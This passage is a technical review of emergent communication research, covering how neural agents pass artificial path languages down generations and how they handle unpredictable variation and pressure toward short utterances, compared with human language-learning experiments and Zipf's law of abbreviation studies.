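An intervention would still be useful when the language encodes order redundantly, through both markers and phrase order. One could take "first up 2 second left 3", swap the phrases but keep their markers, and give the listener "second left 3 first up 2". A listener that relies on markers will still go up first, while one that relies on phrase order will go left first. This would reveal which cue the agents depend on long before either cue disappears from the utterances. But strange input can confuse a network for unrelated reasons, so a wrong answer that fits neither cue shows very little.

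Some newer measures need no listener. *Emergent Language* describes message distinctness, the number of different messages divided by the number of messages in the test. This would fall quickly in a language where thousands of paths share "first right 1", but it would not detect utterances that are all different and all wrong. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) warns that topographic similarity, a popular score for whether similar meanings get similar messages, does not account for variation such as free word order. The study adds separate entropy-based measures of synonymy (several forms for one meaning), freedom of order, and homonymy (one form for several meanings), which is the most useful of the three for detecting lost phrases.

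There is no standard set of metrics. *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) still reports a lack of established metrics for what invented messages encode about images. Measurement is easier for researchers who start from a designed language, because they know what every utterance should mean.

### A checklist for reading a chain

Speaking accuracy can be high in all four of the outcomes below, so it is of little help in telling them apart.

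1. Look at listening accuracy on the parent's utterances, separately for each seed and next to a control chain without the added pressure. If it falls much further than in the control, the outcome is **breakdown**, however short and regular the utterances have become. If different paths now share an utterance, the language itself has lost information. If they don't, train a second listener on the same utterances before blaming the language.
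2. If listening accuracy holds, compare utterance types, length and order entropy with generation 0. Little or no change means **faithful copying**, as in the fixed-order chains of Chaabouni and colleagues.
3. If utterances get shorter or a redundant cue disappears, and this happens in most seeds, the outcome is **optimisation**.
4. If the changes save nothing and go different ways in different seeds, call it **drift**. The free-order chains are an example, since the orders that survived depended on the seed.
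5. Run the chain for at least ten more generations after a change seems to have settled. The mixed language with a preference for short utterances passed every test for optimisation during roughly the first five generations, and then became unintelligible.

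## Feeding the chain unpredictable input

In the redundant languages that Chaabouni and colleagues used, every phrase of every utterance had a marker. A child never heard a phrase without one, so the markers may have survived only because the language was perfectly regular. Lian and colleagues therefore started two chains from languages with unpredictable variation, in which a path has several alternative forms and no rule decides between them. Linguists often teach people miniature languages with this kind of variation, and the learners often make the language more regular.

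### What people do with inconsistent input

Native speakers vary a great deal, but rarely at random. An English speaker may end "running" in *-ing* or *-in*, depending on things like speed and formality. People who learn a language as adults vary less predictably. They may mark the past tense in one sentence and omit it in the next for no apparent reason. Some children have to learn their first language from parents who speak or sign like this. A deaf child known as Simon learned American Sign Language only from his parents, who had learned it in their late teens and used many of its grammatical forms inconsistently, but he used most of those forms regularly.

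Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, recreated this situation in the laboratory. Over six sessions, they taught 40 adults a 51-word language by showing them short scenes and playing a sentence for each. The language was regular except for its determiners, words like "the", which accompanied nouns 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. When the adults described new scenes, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them, a behaviour called probability matching. In a second experiment with a simpler language, adults matched again, but many children aged five to seven regularised.

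Adults also regularise if the variation is messy enough. In Hudson Kam and Newport's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009), 60 adults learned a language in which the main determiner appeared in 60% of noun phrases. In the other 40%, one group heard no determiner, and the other groups heard a "noise" determiner chosen at random from a set of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Adults who heard two noise determiners used the main one 70% of the time, and those who heard sixteen used it nearly 90% of the time. Rarity alone did not cause this, because adults learned rare determiners accurately when each appeared in a consistent context.

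Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, measured how much variation people remove. Some of their 512 participants saw an object named ten times with two nonsense words, perhaps seven times as "buv" and three times as "kal", and then named it ten times themselves. Others had to keep track of six objects at once. Two more groups did the same with coloured marbles drawn from containers, so that the researchers could separate the effect of language from the effect of a heavy memory load. They compared the entropy of what each person saw with the entropy of what that person produced:

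| Task | Average entropy removed | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 0.01 bits (not significant) | about none |
| Marbles, six containers | 0.17 bits | 26% |
| Words, one object | 0.19 bits | 28% |
| Words, six objects | 0.36 bits | 53% |

Words and memory load each led people to regularise, and their effects were roughly additive. When participants estimated the proportions they had seen, their estimates were not biased towards regularity. They seem to have known the proportions fairly well and regularised only when they had to produce something.

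The average share of the more frequent word did not change, because people did not always settle on that word. With six objects, about a quarter of the sequences that became more regular over-used the *less* frequent word, and the shifts cancelled out. Someone who measured only the average share would have concluded that people match the proportions in their input. The same mistake is possible with neural chains, because the average over seeds would look stable if one seed moved towards markers and another moved away from them.

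People also regularise more readily when the more common form is one they already prefer. *With or Without a System*, a study of how people order gestures, uses this tendency in its design.

### How small departures add up along a chain

Kenny Smith and Elizabeth Wonnacott ran chains with people in 2010. Participants learned to describe scenes with one or two moving animals, and the plural marker was randomly either *fip* or *tay*. Most individuals reproduced this variation, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from probability matching. After five generations, some chains used only one marker. More often both survived, but each noun took only one of them, so the marker was predictable from the noun.

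Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, explain how this can happen when individuals barely regularise. A participant who tries to use both markers equally with every noun still ends up using *fip* a little more with "cow" and *tay* a little more with "pig". The next learner notices this accidental pattern and exaggerates it. To test this explanation, they ran ten chains with one person per generation and ten with two, using 150 participants. Two people's accidental patterns should partly cancel out, and the link between noun and marker did develop more slowly when each learner heard two people.

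Each participant labelled the plural scene for each noun only six times. If a speaker's true preference is two thirds *fip*, the share in six answers has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}}{6}} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percentage points, so the next learner often hears something quite different from what the speaker intended. A neural parent that produces six utterances for each of some 70,000 paths gives its child about 425,000 utterances. The same formula then gives 0.07 percentage points. Sampling accidents can therefore do almost nothing to the overall proportions in a neural chain. If those proportions shift, the cause has to be in how the networks learn. The networks can certainly have leanings, as the narrowing of free order in the 2019 chains suggests.

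A slight leaning would be enough. Suppose that each learner over-matches a little, so that the odds of the majority form (its share divided by the share of all the others) rise to the power 1.2 in each generation:

$$\frac{p_{g+1}}{1-p_{g+1}} = \left(\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}\right)^{1.2}$$

If the majority form starts at two thirds, its odds are 2. After one generation they are $2^{1.2} \approx 2.3$, and after ten they are $2^{1.2^{10}} \approx 73$.

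| Generation | Majority share with slight over-matching | With exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 66.7% |

An experimenter who tested one generation would probably miss a real difference of three points, because in a test with 36 answers, about the size that Hudson Kam and Newport used, chance alone moves one participant's share by about eight points. So it matters whether networks match exactly or only approximately.

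### Regular does not mean economical

The over-matching learner in this example makes the language more regular by strengthening whichever form is already ahead. This can have a different result from removing what listeners don't need, as it does in the 2017 experiment by Maryia Fedzechkina, Elissa Newport and Florian Jaeger, which Lian and colleagues took as their model.

*Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) describes the experiment's design. Two groups of 20 people spent three days learning a language from short videos, such as a chef hugging a referee. A marker followed two thirds of the objects and none of the subjects. In one group's language, the order was always subject, object, verb, so the marker wasn't needed. In the other group's language, the subject and object each came first half the time, so in the third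 of sentences without a marker, nobody could tell who was hugging whom.

Both groups kept the order proportions they had heard. But the flexible-order group used the marker significantly more than the fixed-order group, which reduced its use over the three days. Flexible-order learners also tended to use the marker more with one order than with the other, which gives the listener more information without adding many words.

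Over-matching cannot explain this. The marked form was the majority form in both languages, so learners who merely favoured the majority would have marked more objects in both, but the fixed-order group marked fewer. Repeating slight over-matching over many generations also seems unlikely to produce the trade-off between order and markers that Fedzechkina's participants showed, though Lian and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that it could. A chain of over-matching learners that started with markers on two thirds of its phrases would end with markers on nearly all of them, whether or not word order already made the meaning clear. To reproduce the human result, the learners also need a pressure to save effort, to be understood, or both.

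People seem to regularise more when they have another person in mind. Smith and colleagues report an experiment by Amy Perfors in which adults learned object names with meaningless endings. The most common ending appeared 60% of the time, and adults who just had to recall the names matched this rate fairly well. When Perfors told adults to try to give the same answers as another participant, whom they could not contact, they used the most common ending about 80% of the time.

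### Why networks reproduce the proportions

Networks trained on pairs of meanings and utterances have a simple reason to match. The loss that pushes a speaker to spread its probability over every correct order of a path, known as cross-entropy, also pushes it to copy unequal proportions. Suppose that one word is right in a share $p$ of the examples, another word is right in the rest, and nothing in the input shows which to expect. If the network gives the first word the probability $q$, its average loss is

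$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this function is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only where $q = p$. A network therefore does best when it gives each word exactly the probability it has in the data. A parent that samples from these probabilities passes the same proportions to its child.

With $p = 2/3$, a network that gives the majority word a probability of 2/3 has an average loss of 0.637. One that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.838, and one that gives it 100% has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to a third of the examples.

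Whether probability matching is the best strategy depends on the learner's goal. In older experiments that Hudson Kam and Newport describe, adults guessed which of two lights would flash next, when one flashed 70% of the time. They typically guessed that light on about 70% of trials, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always guessing it would make them right 70% of the time. A learner that earns points for correct guesses should therefore regularise completely, but cross-entropy scores the whole distribution, and the original distribution scores best.

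The pressure towards exact matching is weak, though. A learner that moves from 66.7% to 69.7%, as in the example above, raises its loss by only 0.002, or about 0.3%. A small bias in the architecture or training procedure could easily persist despite this penalty and compound over generations. The algebra rules out a large departure from exact matching in a well-trained network, but only an experiment can show whether there is a small one.

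Researchers can also build in over-matching deliberately by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a language model's sampling is. For a single choice between two words, sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of about 0.83 gives the exponent of 1.2 used above. Lian and colleagues had no such condition. It would be easy to add, and it would also reduce the number of rare, mistaken words that parents pass on.

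The 2023 networks behaved as the algebra predicts. They learned the two languages of Fedzechkina's experiment from pairs of meanings and utterances, and the researchers drew a new utterance for each meaning after every epoch so that no network could memorise an arbitrary choice. Over 20 random seeds, the proportions of the two word orders settled at the input values within a few epochs and stayed there. Marking did much the same, but in the fixed-order language Lian and colleagues found slightly more markers than the 66.7% in the input, a small step towards over-matching and away from economy. The 2023 study did not pass its languages down a chain, so it does not show whether the excess would grow. The proportions changed much more when the researchers then trained the agents with a communicative reward.

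Results are mixed on whether limited memory makes neural learners regularise. According to the popular "less is more" account, children regularise more than adults because they have too little memory to store rare forms. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found a similar effect in agents that invent their own codes, where networks with smaller hidden layers developed more regular languages. But the agents in the path chains, which have only 20 hidden units, still preserved a mixture of three kinds of utterance for 20 generations in the next experiment. The account is also disputed for people. Perfors increased adult learners' memory load in seven different ways while they studied a language, and none changed how much they regularised.

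*Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested two older OpenAI language models on a miniature language with nine nouns. In one condition, five nouns took the regular marker *-ka* and four were exceptions. In the other, three were regular and six were exceptions. The regular marker occurred 75.5% of the time in the input of the first condition and 59.2% in that of the second, and adults used it at close to those rates. o3-mini was close to the adults, at 75.6% and 56.7%, but gpt-4o used the marker far less often than it appeared in the input, at 41.7% and 5.0%. Children had used it 91.7% of the time in the first condition and 16.9% in the second. Two models are too few to establish a general rule about how neural learners treat inconsistent input.

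### Three kinds of utterance in one language

For the first of their two variable languages, Lian and colleagues put six utterances for each path into the training corpus: two in fixed order with markers, two in fixed order without markers and two in free order with markers. Two thirds therefore had markers, and two thirds had fixed order. Each utterance followed one type consistently, and only the choice of type was unpredictable. They wanted to see whether the agents would come to prefer one type.

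Over 20 generations, the proportions of the three types stayed roughly stable. Children matched their parents well, but listening accuracy fell slowly and the share of utterances that fitted no type rose steadily. Hardly any utterances marked some phrases but not others, although the set-up allowed this. Lian and colleagues publish utterances for one four-segment path, and all those from generation 10 of this chain still describe the path correctly.

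This stability makes sense given how a speaker produces an utterance. If the first word is a command, such as "up", the utterance has no markers and follows the order of the path, so every later word is determined. If the first word is a marker, every phrase will have one, and only the order of the phrases is undecided. The network has to reproduce a few proportions accurately at a few points in the utterance, which cross-entropy training does well.

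Fedzechkina's participants changed their marking within three days, so 20 generations of networks were more conservative than one generation of people. But the mixed language is a slightly odd test of whether agents drop redundant markers. In the human experiment, marked and unmarked sentences had the same order, and learners only had to use one form less often. In the mixed language, a third of the utterances had free order and needed markers. An agent that used fewer markers everywhere would have made these unintelligible. It would instead have had to give up one type of utterance, which is a bigger change. The chain did this temporarily once the researchers added a preference for short utterances.

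### Markers that disappear at random

The other variable language is closer to the human experiment. Half of its utterances have fixed order and half have free order, and each marker has an independent 10% chance of being missing. For the path up two, left three and down one, a speaker might produce "first up 2 left 3 down 1", "second left 3 first up 2 down 1" or, very rarely, "left 3 down 1 up 2" with no markers at all. Lian and colleagues expected the agents either to stop using markers or to use them more consistently.

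Listening accuracy fell rapidly, and utterances that fitted none of the designed patterns soon dominated. The language broke down before the researchers could see any regularisation.

The researchers limited this language to paths of at most four segments, because listing every correct utterance during validation took too long. Four phrases have 24 possible orders, and each of the four markers can be present or absent, so a path can have up to 24 × 2⁴ = 384 forms. A mixed-language path of the same length has 25. The large number of forms makes the language look hopelessly ambiguous, but it isn't:

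| Missing markers, out of four | Share of utterances | Can a listener recover the roles? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | Yes |
| One | 29.2% | Yes, by elimination |
| Two or more | 5.2% | Often, if the phrases are in path order |

If only the marker for the third segment is missing, the unmarked phrase must be the third. When two markers are missing, a listener can assume that the unmarked phrases follow the order of the path. This is correct for the half of utterances that are in fixed order and for about half of the others. A listener that knew the grammar perfectly would misinterpret about 1.4% of four-segment utterances.

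This ambiguity also shouldn't build up over generations. A child learning to speak trains on each utterance paired with its path, so an utterance missing two markers is still a correct example of how to express that path. As long as each generation drops 10% of its markers, the last listener faces the same 1.4% ambiguity as the first.

### Why 10% was enough

Learning errors that accumulate are a likelier cause. Lian and colleagues did not test this, but their published samples for the path of one step right, two up, one down and three right are suggestive:

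| Generation | Different utterances | Correct for the path | Phrases without a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 of 21 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 of 24 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 2 of 24 |

These counts are tiny and come from one path, but the first agent, which learned directly from the grammar, already made mistakes. The first agents in the other chains made none in the samples for the same path. By generation 10 the language no longer worked, because the agents gave wrong distances, repeated some segments and left out others. But the share of phrases without a marker stayed near 10%, about the same as in the original grammar, so the agents were still probability matching.

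The marker-dropping language probably produces more errors because it leaves more choices open. For a four-segment path, its entropy is about 5.0 bits per utterance, compared with about 3.0 for the mixed language. The extra choices arise because the speaker has to choose between a marker and a bare command at every phrase. Wherever several words are correct, the network has to spread its probability over all of them, and it is likely to put a little more on wrong words. Sampling then passes some of these wrong words on to the child.

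Missing markers may also make it harder for the speaker to track what it has already expressed. When every phrase has a marker, the markers written so far show which segments remain. If "second" and "fourth" have appeared, for example, the first and third are left. An unmarked phrase doesn't show which segment it covered. Three of the five faulty utterances from generations 0 and 5 look like errors of this kind. One, from the first agent, is "first right 1 up 1 third down 1 second up 2 fourth right 3", which expresses the upward segment without a marker and then again with one. Another, from generation 5, is "third down 1 right 3 fourth right 3 first right 1", which gives the fourth segment twice and leaves out the second. It would be easy to check whether such repeats follow unmarked phrases more often than marked ones across the whole test set.

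The 2023 experiments, with different networks and a different set of meanings, also suggest that this kind of input damages learning itself. Speakers of the fixed-order language with optional markers were almost perfect on new meanings, but speakers of the flexible-order language produced an acceptable utterance only 84.5% of the time, even though any of four utterances counted as correct. Their listeners recovered only 38.7% of new meanings. Ambiguity in the language, which Lian and colleagues give as the reason for the low listening score, can't explain most of the shortfall. Two thirds of the utterances are unambiguous, so a listener that had learned the grammar and guessed on the rest would score about 83%. The networks had only 480 meanings to learn from, so they may have struggled more than agents that see tens of thousands of paths. The comparison suggests that optional markers do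 little harm on their own, and that learning suffers when the order varies too.

Several small changes to the 2021 experiment would separate the explanations. If the grammar never dropped more than one marker per utterance, the language would be unambiguous but almost as unpredictable, so if that chain still broke down, ambiguity could not be the cause. Dropping 10% of the markers from a fixed-order language would show whether the combination of dropped markers and free order matters. If learning errors cause the breakdown, a larger network should make fewer of them and the chain should last longer. If the researchers filtered each parent's output to remove utterances that do not identify their paths, the chain should survive and might run long enough to show whether the agents regularise.

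The code and data are public, and a rerun would also settle whether speaking accuracy fell, as the published text reports, or stayed high, as the note on the plot implies. The note is probably more reliable, since it was written to explain why readers cannot see the curve. If the note is right, children kept matching their parents after most of what the parents produced had become wrong, much as they did in the chains with a preference for short utterances. If the text is right, the parents' errors had become so scattered that a child's utterance often matched none of the 24 parent utterances that the researchers sampled for comparison.

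## Adding a pressure toward short utterances

Human languages are usually thought to lose markers because speakers save effort, but a neural speaker has no comparable reason to be brief. It learns to match its parent, and this training penalizes fifteen predictable words hardly more than ten. Lian and colleagues therefore added a preference for short utterances to the chain. They tested it on the fixed-order language with markers and on the mixed language, which had kept its three kinds of utterance for 20 generations without this preference.

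### Choosing the shortest of several candidates

The pressure acts only at the hand-over, when a parent produces the utterances that its child will learn from. Lian gives the clearer version of the procedure, which amounts to this:

```
for each path t in the child's training set:
    repeat n times:
        candidates = ℓ utterances sampled from the parent for t
        chosen     = the shortest candidate
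        add the pair (t, chosen) to the child's corpus
```

Here *n* is the number of utterances that the child hears for each path, and ℓ sets the strength of the pressure. The more candidates the parent samples, the more likely it is that one of them is short. Lian and colleagues tried ℓ = 1, 3, 5 and 8. With ℓ = 1 there is no selection, and the chain works exactly as it did in 2019.

The child trains only on the chosen utterances in the usual way, and its loss has no term for length. Generation 0 learns from the designers' corpus without selection, so the first effects appear in generation 1.

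This design leaves the training procedure unchanged and uses the variety that sampling already produces. But the rule compares only word counts, so it selects a candidate that leaves out part of the path over a complete one.

Anyone repeating the experiment should report the value of ℓ rather than a label, because Lian calls ℓ = 3 low pressure in one experiment and medium pressure in the next. A larger ℓ also requires more sampling, so a parent that would otherwise produce 425,000 utterances has to produce about 3.4 million at ℓ = 8.

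### Whole phrases vanish and the markers stay

Lian and colleagues expected the markers to disappear gradually, since fixed order without markers is the shortest way to describe a path completely. They ran the fixed-order language with markers for ten generations at each strength of the pressure.

Average length fell, and it fell faster with larger ℓ. Speaking accuracy stayed stable, as expected when the parent's own samples define what is correct, but listening accuracy dropped severely. At ℓ = 3, utterances that fit none of the designed patterns became more common from about the fifth generation on. This timing is approximate because Lian and colleagues publish these results as curves and state no accuracies in the text.

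The sample path from earlier (one step right, two up, one down, three right) shows what went wrong. In generation 10, its six samples contain three different utterances, of nine, six and three words instead of twelve:

```
first right 1 second up 2 third down 1
first right 1 second up 2
first right 1
```

Each utterance matches the start of the correct one but stops too early, and every remaining phrase still has its marker. The agents dropped words that a listener needed while keeping words it could do without.

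### How a rare error takes over

A short calculation shows how this can happen even if the parents make very few mistakes. Suppose that a share $p$ of a parent's utterances for a path are a shorter variant. The child hears the longer form only if all ℓ candidates are long, which has probability $(1-p)^\ell$. The shorter variant therefore makes up $1-(1-p)^\ell$ of what the child hears. If the child reproduces the proportions of its input, as the networks mostly did with unpredictable variation, the same thing happens again in the next generation, and the share of the longer form rises to the power ℓ each time. After $g$ generations, the shorter variant has the share

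$$p_g = 1-(1-p_0)^{\ell^g}$$

where $p_0$ is its share in the speech of generation 0. As long as the variant is rare, its share grows about ℓ-fold per generation. Over-matching, the tendency discussed earlier, strengthens whichever form is already ahead. Selection for length strengthens the shorter form however rare it is.

Suppose that generation 0 cuts an utterance short once in a thousand times:

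| Generation | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 5 | ℓ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 12% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 22% | 96% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

This is a simplified model, not a result that Lian and colleagues report. It assumes that children copy proportions exactly, that the error is equally common for every path, and that later generations neither add errors nor repair them. The 0.1% starting rate is a guess. With ℓ = 3, the curve fits the reported surge from generation 5, but this is weak evidence for the model, because tripling the starting rate or cutting it to a third moves the whole curve by one generation.

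The same arithmetic suggests that more accurate networks would not solve the problem, because an error rate ten times lower delays the takeover by only about two generations at ℓ = 3. Researchers could measure the initial share of truncated utterances, instead of guessing it, by sampling a few thousand utterances from generation 0 before starting the chain. The formula would then predict when the language breaks down at each ℓ.

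The two missing factors have opposite effects. New errors in every generation would bring the takeover forward by about a third of a generation at ℓ = 3, while repair would delay or prevent it. If children reproduce only a fraction $r$ of their parents' rare errors, the errors' share grows by a factor of about $r\ell$ per generation, so they spread only if $r\ell$ is greater than 1. Without pressure, any repair keeps rare errors rare. With pressure, children would have to repair more than two thirds of them at ℓ = 3 and more than seven eighths at ℓ = 8. This may be why the same networks could copy a language faithfully for ten generations but lost it once selection began.

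### Why selection cannot find the markers

In the fixed-order language with markers, each path has exactly one correct utterance. Any shorter candidate is therefore a mistake, and selection can act only on mistakes. It favours the ones that save the most words, as a path of four segments shows:

| What the parent leaves out | Words | Can a listener recover the path? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | Yes |
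| One marker | 11 | Yes |
| The last phrase | 9 | No |
| All four markers | 8 | Yes |
| The last two phrases | 6 | No |
| The last three phrases | 3 | No |

Dropping a marker saves one word, while dropping a phrase saves three. The parent can also drop any number of final phrases with one wrong choice, by ending the utterance early after a complete phrase. To reach the eight-word version in one go, it would have to skip all four markers. If each omission had a probability of 0.1% and they were independent, this would happen once in a trillion utterances. The markers could still disappear one at a time, but a candidate with one marker missing loses to any truncated candidate that appears alongside it.

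The formula applies to utterances of any length. If $F(k)$ is the share of a parent's utterances with at most $k$ words, the corresponding share of the utterances the child hears is $1-(1-F(k))^\ell$. Once nine-word utterances have spread, six-word ones spread next, and then three-word ones. The rule sets no minimum length, so utterances can keep shrinking until they contain no words.

In generation 5 of the ℓ = 3 chain, two of the three published variants are longer than the correct utterance, because both add words for a fifth segment that isn't in the path. Selection for short utterances works against these variants, so they must come from learning. Perhaps children that hear truncated utterances for some paths no longer learn a reliable link between the number of segments and the number of phrases, and so produce too many phrases as well as too few. Lian and colleagues did not test this.

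### The mixed language improves and then breaks down

The mixed language gives selection something valid to choose. A third of its utterances have fixed order and no markers, and these are a third shorter than the other two kinds. With ℓ = 3, the formula gives

| Generation | Share of fixed order without markers | Average words per utterance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 13.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 11.2 |
| 2 | 97% | 9.9 |
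| 3 | almost 100% | 9.8 |

The averages assume that nobody drops a phrase. Lian reports that by the second generation the language had reached the shortest length at which it still worked, and that the two kinds of utterance with markers disappeared. This is a better test of the formula than the previous one, because the starting share comes from the design of the language, not a guess.

For about five generations, this chain lost its redundant markers and kept a fixed order, as linguists would predict, and listeners still understood it. This was the only experiment in which the agents' language became more economical without losing its meaning. But the change came from the selection rule, since the same networks had kept all three kinds of utterance when nothing favoured the short ones.

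Once nearly every utterance had the minimum length, only incomplete utterances could be shorter. By the formula, a truncation rate of 0.1% would still be below 10% in generation 4 and would pass 50% in generation 6. The published samples fit this order. All six samples from generation 5 are the correct eight-word utterance, but those from generation 10 also include "right 1 up 2" and "right 1". By then, listening accuracy had fallen rapidly, and the language ended up unintelligible.

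A simple follow-up would be to set ℓ back to 1 after the third generation, to test whether a temporary pressure is enough. The shorter language would probably survive, because the networks copy regular languages well. However, the researcher could only tell when to remove the pressure by measuring the listener's performance.

### Length penalties with a listener in the loop

In another family of experiments, a speaker and a listener invent a code together, so a message that is too short loses them points. Researchers have mostly asked whether these codes follow Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency of frequent words to be short. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes the law's initial absence from these codes as perhaps the clearest mismatch between human and machine languages.

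Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, gave the speaker one of 1,000 items, some far more frequent than others. The speaker sent a message of up to 30 symbols, and the listener had to identify the item. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message, weighted by frequency, was 29.40 symbols long, and the most frequent items got the longest messages. By the same measure, English words average 3.68 letters, and the best possible code would average 2.29 symbols.

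The researchers traced this to the listener. Untrained speakers have no leaning towards long messages, but longer messages leave an untrained listener in more distinct internal states, which makes them easier to tell apart. The listener gains from length and the speaker pays nothing for it. Chaabouni and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,|m|$$

where $|m|$ is the length of the message and $\alpha$ the strength of the pressure. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average fell to 7.22 and frequent items got shorter messages than rare ones. Training also became slower, and fewer runs succeeded as $\alpha$ rose. In one setting, a value of 1 brought the code close to the optimum, and the researchers could not train the agents at all with larger values.

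Too much pressure therefore ruins communication here too, but the researcher finds out at once because the agents never learn to play the game. In the chain, the researcher can't detect the failure from speaking accuracy.

The law alone is weak evidence that agents save effort. Untrained speakers that must give every item a different message also obey it if the alphabet is small. They choose symbols roughly at random, and the frequent items tend to come up first and take the short messages. A study that reports the law should therefore compare its trained agents with this random baseline.

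Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, found that a length penalty that comes too early prevents the agents from finding a good code. They tied its strength to the agents' accuracy:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{accuracy}^{45}}{10}$$

The penalty is about 0.001 at 90% accuracy, 0.010 at 95% and 0.064 at 99%. If shorter messages cause misunderstandings, the penalty almost disappears and the speaker can recover. A fixed ℓ doesn't fall with accuracy, so the pressure on the chain stayed just as strong after the listeners had stopped understanding anything.

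The penalty alone still did not shorten the messages. To find out why, Rita and colleagues replaced one symbol at a time with a random one and checked whether the listener's answer changed. In a standard code, with messages of about 30 symbols, only 3.3 symbols on average affected the answer, and these were at the very end. Shortening the messages lowered accuracy, which switched off the penalty.

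They solved this with an "impatient" listener, which guesses the item after every symbol and trains on the average loss of all its guesses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{listener}} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t} \mathcal{L}_k$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss of the guess after symbol $k$, and $t$ is the position of the last symbol. Both agents now do better if the message identifies the item early, so the informative symbols move to the front and the speaker can cut the rest. The average length, counting every item equally, fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.49, close to the average of 5.46 letters for common words in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. The impatient listener produced the law of abbreviation even without the penalty, but those messages still had about 20 symbols.

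These codes could lose most of their symbols because those symbols carried no information. The path languages have much less redundancy. Once the markers are gone, nearly every word carries information, except perhaps the quantity 1, which a listener could assume by default. Any further shortening would remove part of the path.

A penalty can also be too weak to shorten messages much. Edwards, Rohde and Conklin (2023), in *Anaphoric Structure Emerges Between Neural Networks*, let agents invent a code for sentences like "John walks and Mary walks", where part of the meaning repeats. With $\alpha = 0.15$, communication stayed almost perfect, but the average length fell only from 9.92 to 9.58 symbols out of a maximum of ten. With or without the penalty, the agents reserved some strings of symbols for repeated material, a little like pronouns in human languages. They did this slightly more with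 the penalty, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

### Effort that isn't length

Word count is a crude measure of effort. Lian and colleagues recommend subtler measures that account for grammatical structure and mental effort, and several studies have tried similar ones.

Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, replaced the penalty with random noise, added to the numbers that the speaker's network carries from one symbol to the next. The noise imitates human short-term memory, which holds the words a person is about to say but fades, so long words may be harder to produce. Without noise, the correlation between an item's frequency rank and the length of its message was 0.327, where positive values mean that frequent items get longer messages. With the strongest noise it fell to 0.008, so message length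 was almost unrelated to frequency. Only 6 of 32 runs succeeded at this strength, compared with 11 of 16 without noise.

With noise in the listener's memory or random changes to symbols in transit, the correlation was between 0.236 and 0.280. The changes in transit also made the messages more redundant, which makes sense because a repeated cue can still get through when one copy is damaged. Adding noisy transmission to a chain might therefore create a pressure to keep markers, which the chains so far have lacked.

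Ueda and Washio also found that some of the excess length in earlier work came from the training method. Researchers usually give the speaker a bonus for unpredictable choices, so that it explores. The bonus also discourages the speaker from becoming certain that a message should end, so messages grow longer. When Ueda and Washio weakened the bonus for later symbols, messages became shorter.

*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) describes a pressure on pronunciation instead of length. The researchers added a toy constraint that favoured alternating even- and odd-numbered symbols, loosely like the alternation of consonants and vowels. The codes became more concatenative, which means that they expressed the parts of a meaning with separate, consecutive pieces of the message. The paper also gives a less interesting explanation, that a predictable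 alternation leaves fewer possible messages and so makes any code look more regular.

In their 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues measured effort by the distance between words that belong together, such as a verb and its object. People find long distances harder to process and tend to choose word orders that keep related words close. The agents first learned a language in which half the utterances had short distances and half had long ones, and then used it to communicate. When the language put the verb first, 89% of their utterances had short distances by the end, but when it put the verb last, the agents came to prefer long distances.

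The agents were putting short phrases before long ones, which reduces the distance in one language and increases it in the other. They developed a consistent preference for short distances only when the researchers used an impatient listener, like that of Rita and colleagues. The result is limited because Zhang and colleagues could not train agents with this listener on the full set of meanings and had to use half of it. Still, it suggests that a realistic effort pressure may have to come from the listener as much as from the speaker.

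### People under time pressure

In *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) added or removed each pressure separately in an experiment with 124 adults. Participants learned names for two alien objects, one of which appeared three times as often as the other. Each object had its own long name, *zopekil* or *zopudon*, and both shared the short name *zop*. During training, the long and short names appeared equally often with each object. Participants then chose a name each time an object appeared.

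In two of the four conditions, a partner had to identify the object from the name. In one of these and one other condition, participants had to hold down the mouse while the letters appeared, one every 1.2 seconds, so a long name took 8.4 seconds and a short one 3.6. The researchers promised a bonus for speed in both timed conditions, and in the one with a partner the bonus also required correct answers.

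| Condition | Partner has to understand | Long names take longer | What most participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Yes | Yes | *zop* for the frequent object, the long name for the rare one |
| Accuracy | Yes | No | Long names for both |
| Time | No | Yes | *zop* for both |
| Neither | No | No | Mostly long names |

The solution in the combined condition averages four letters per name ((24 × 3 + 8 × 7) / 32), compared with seven if only the long names are used. The participants who worked against the clock without a partner used three letters per name, which saved only one more letter, and their names conveyed no information.

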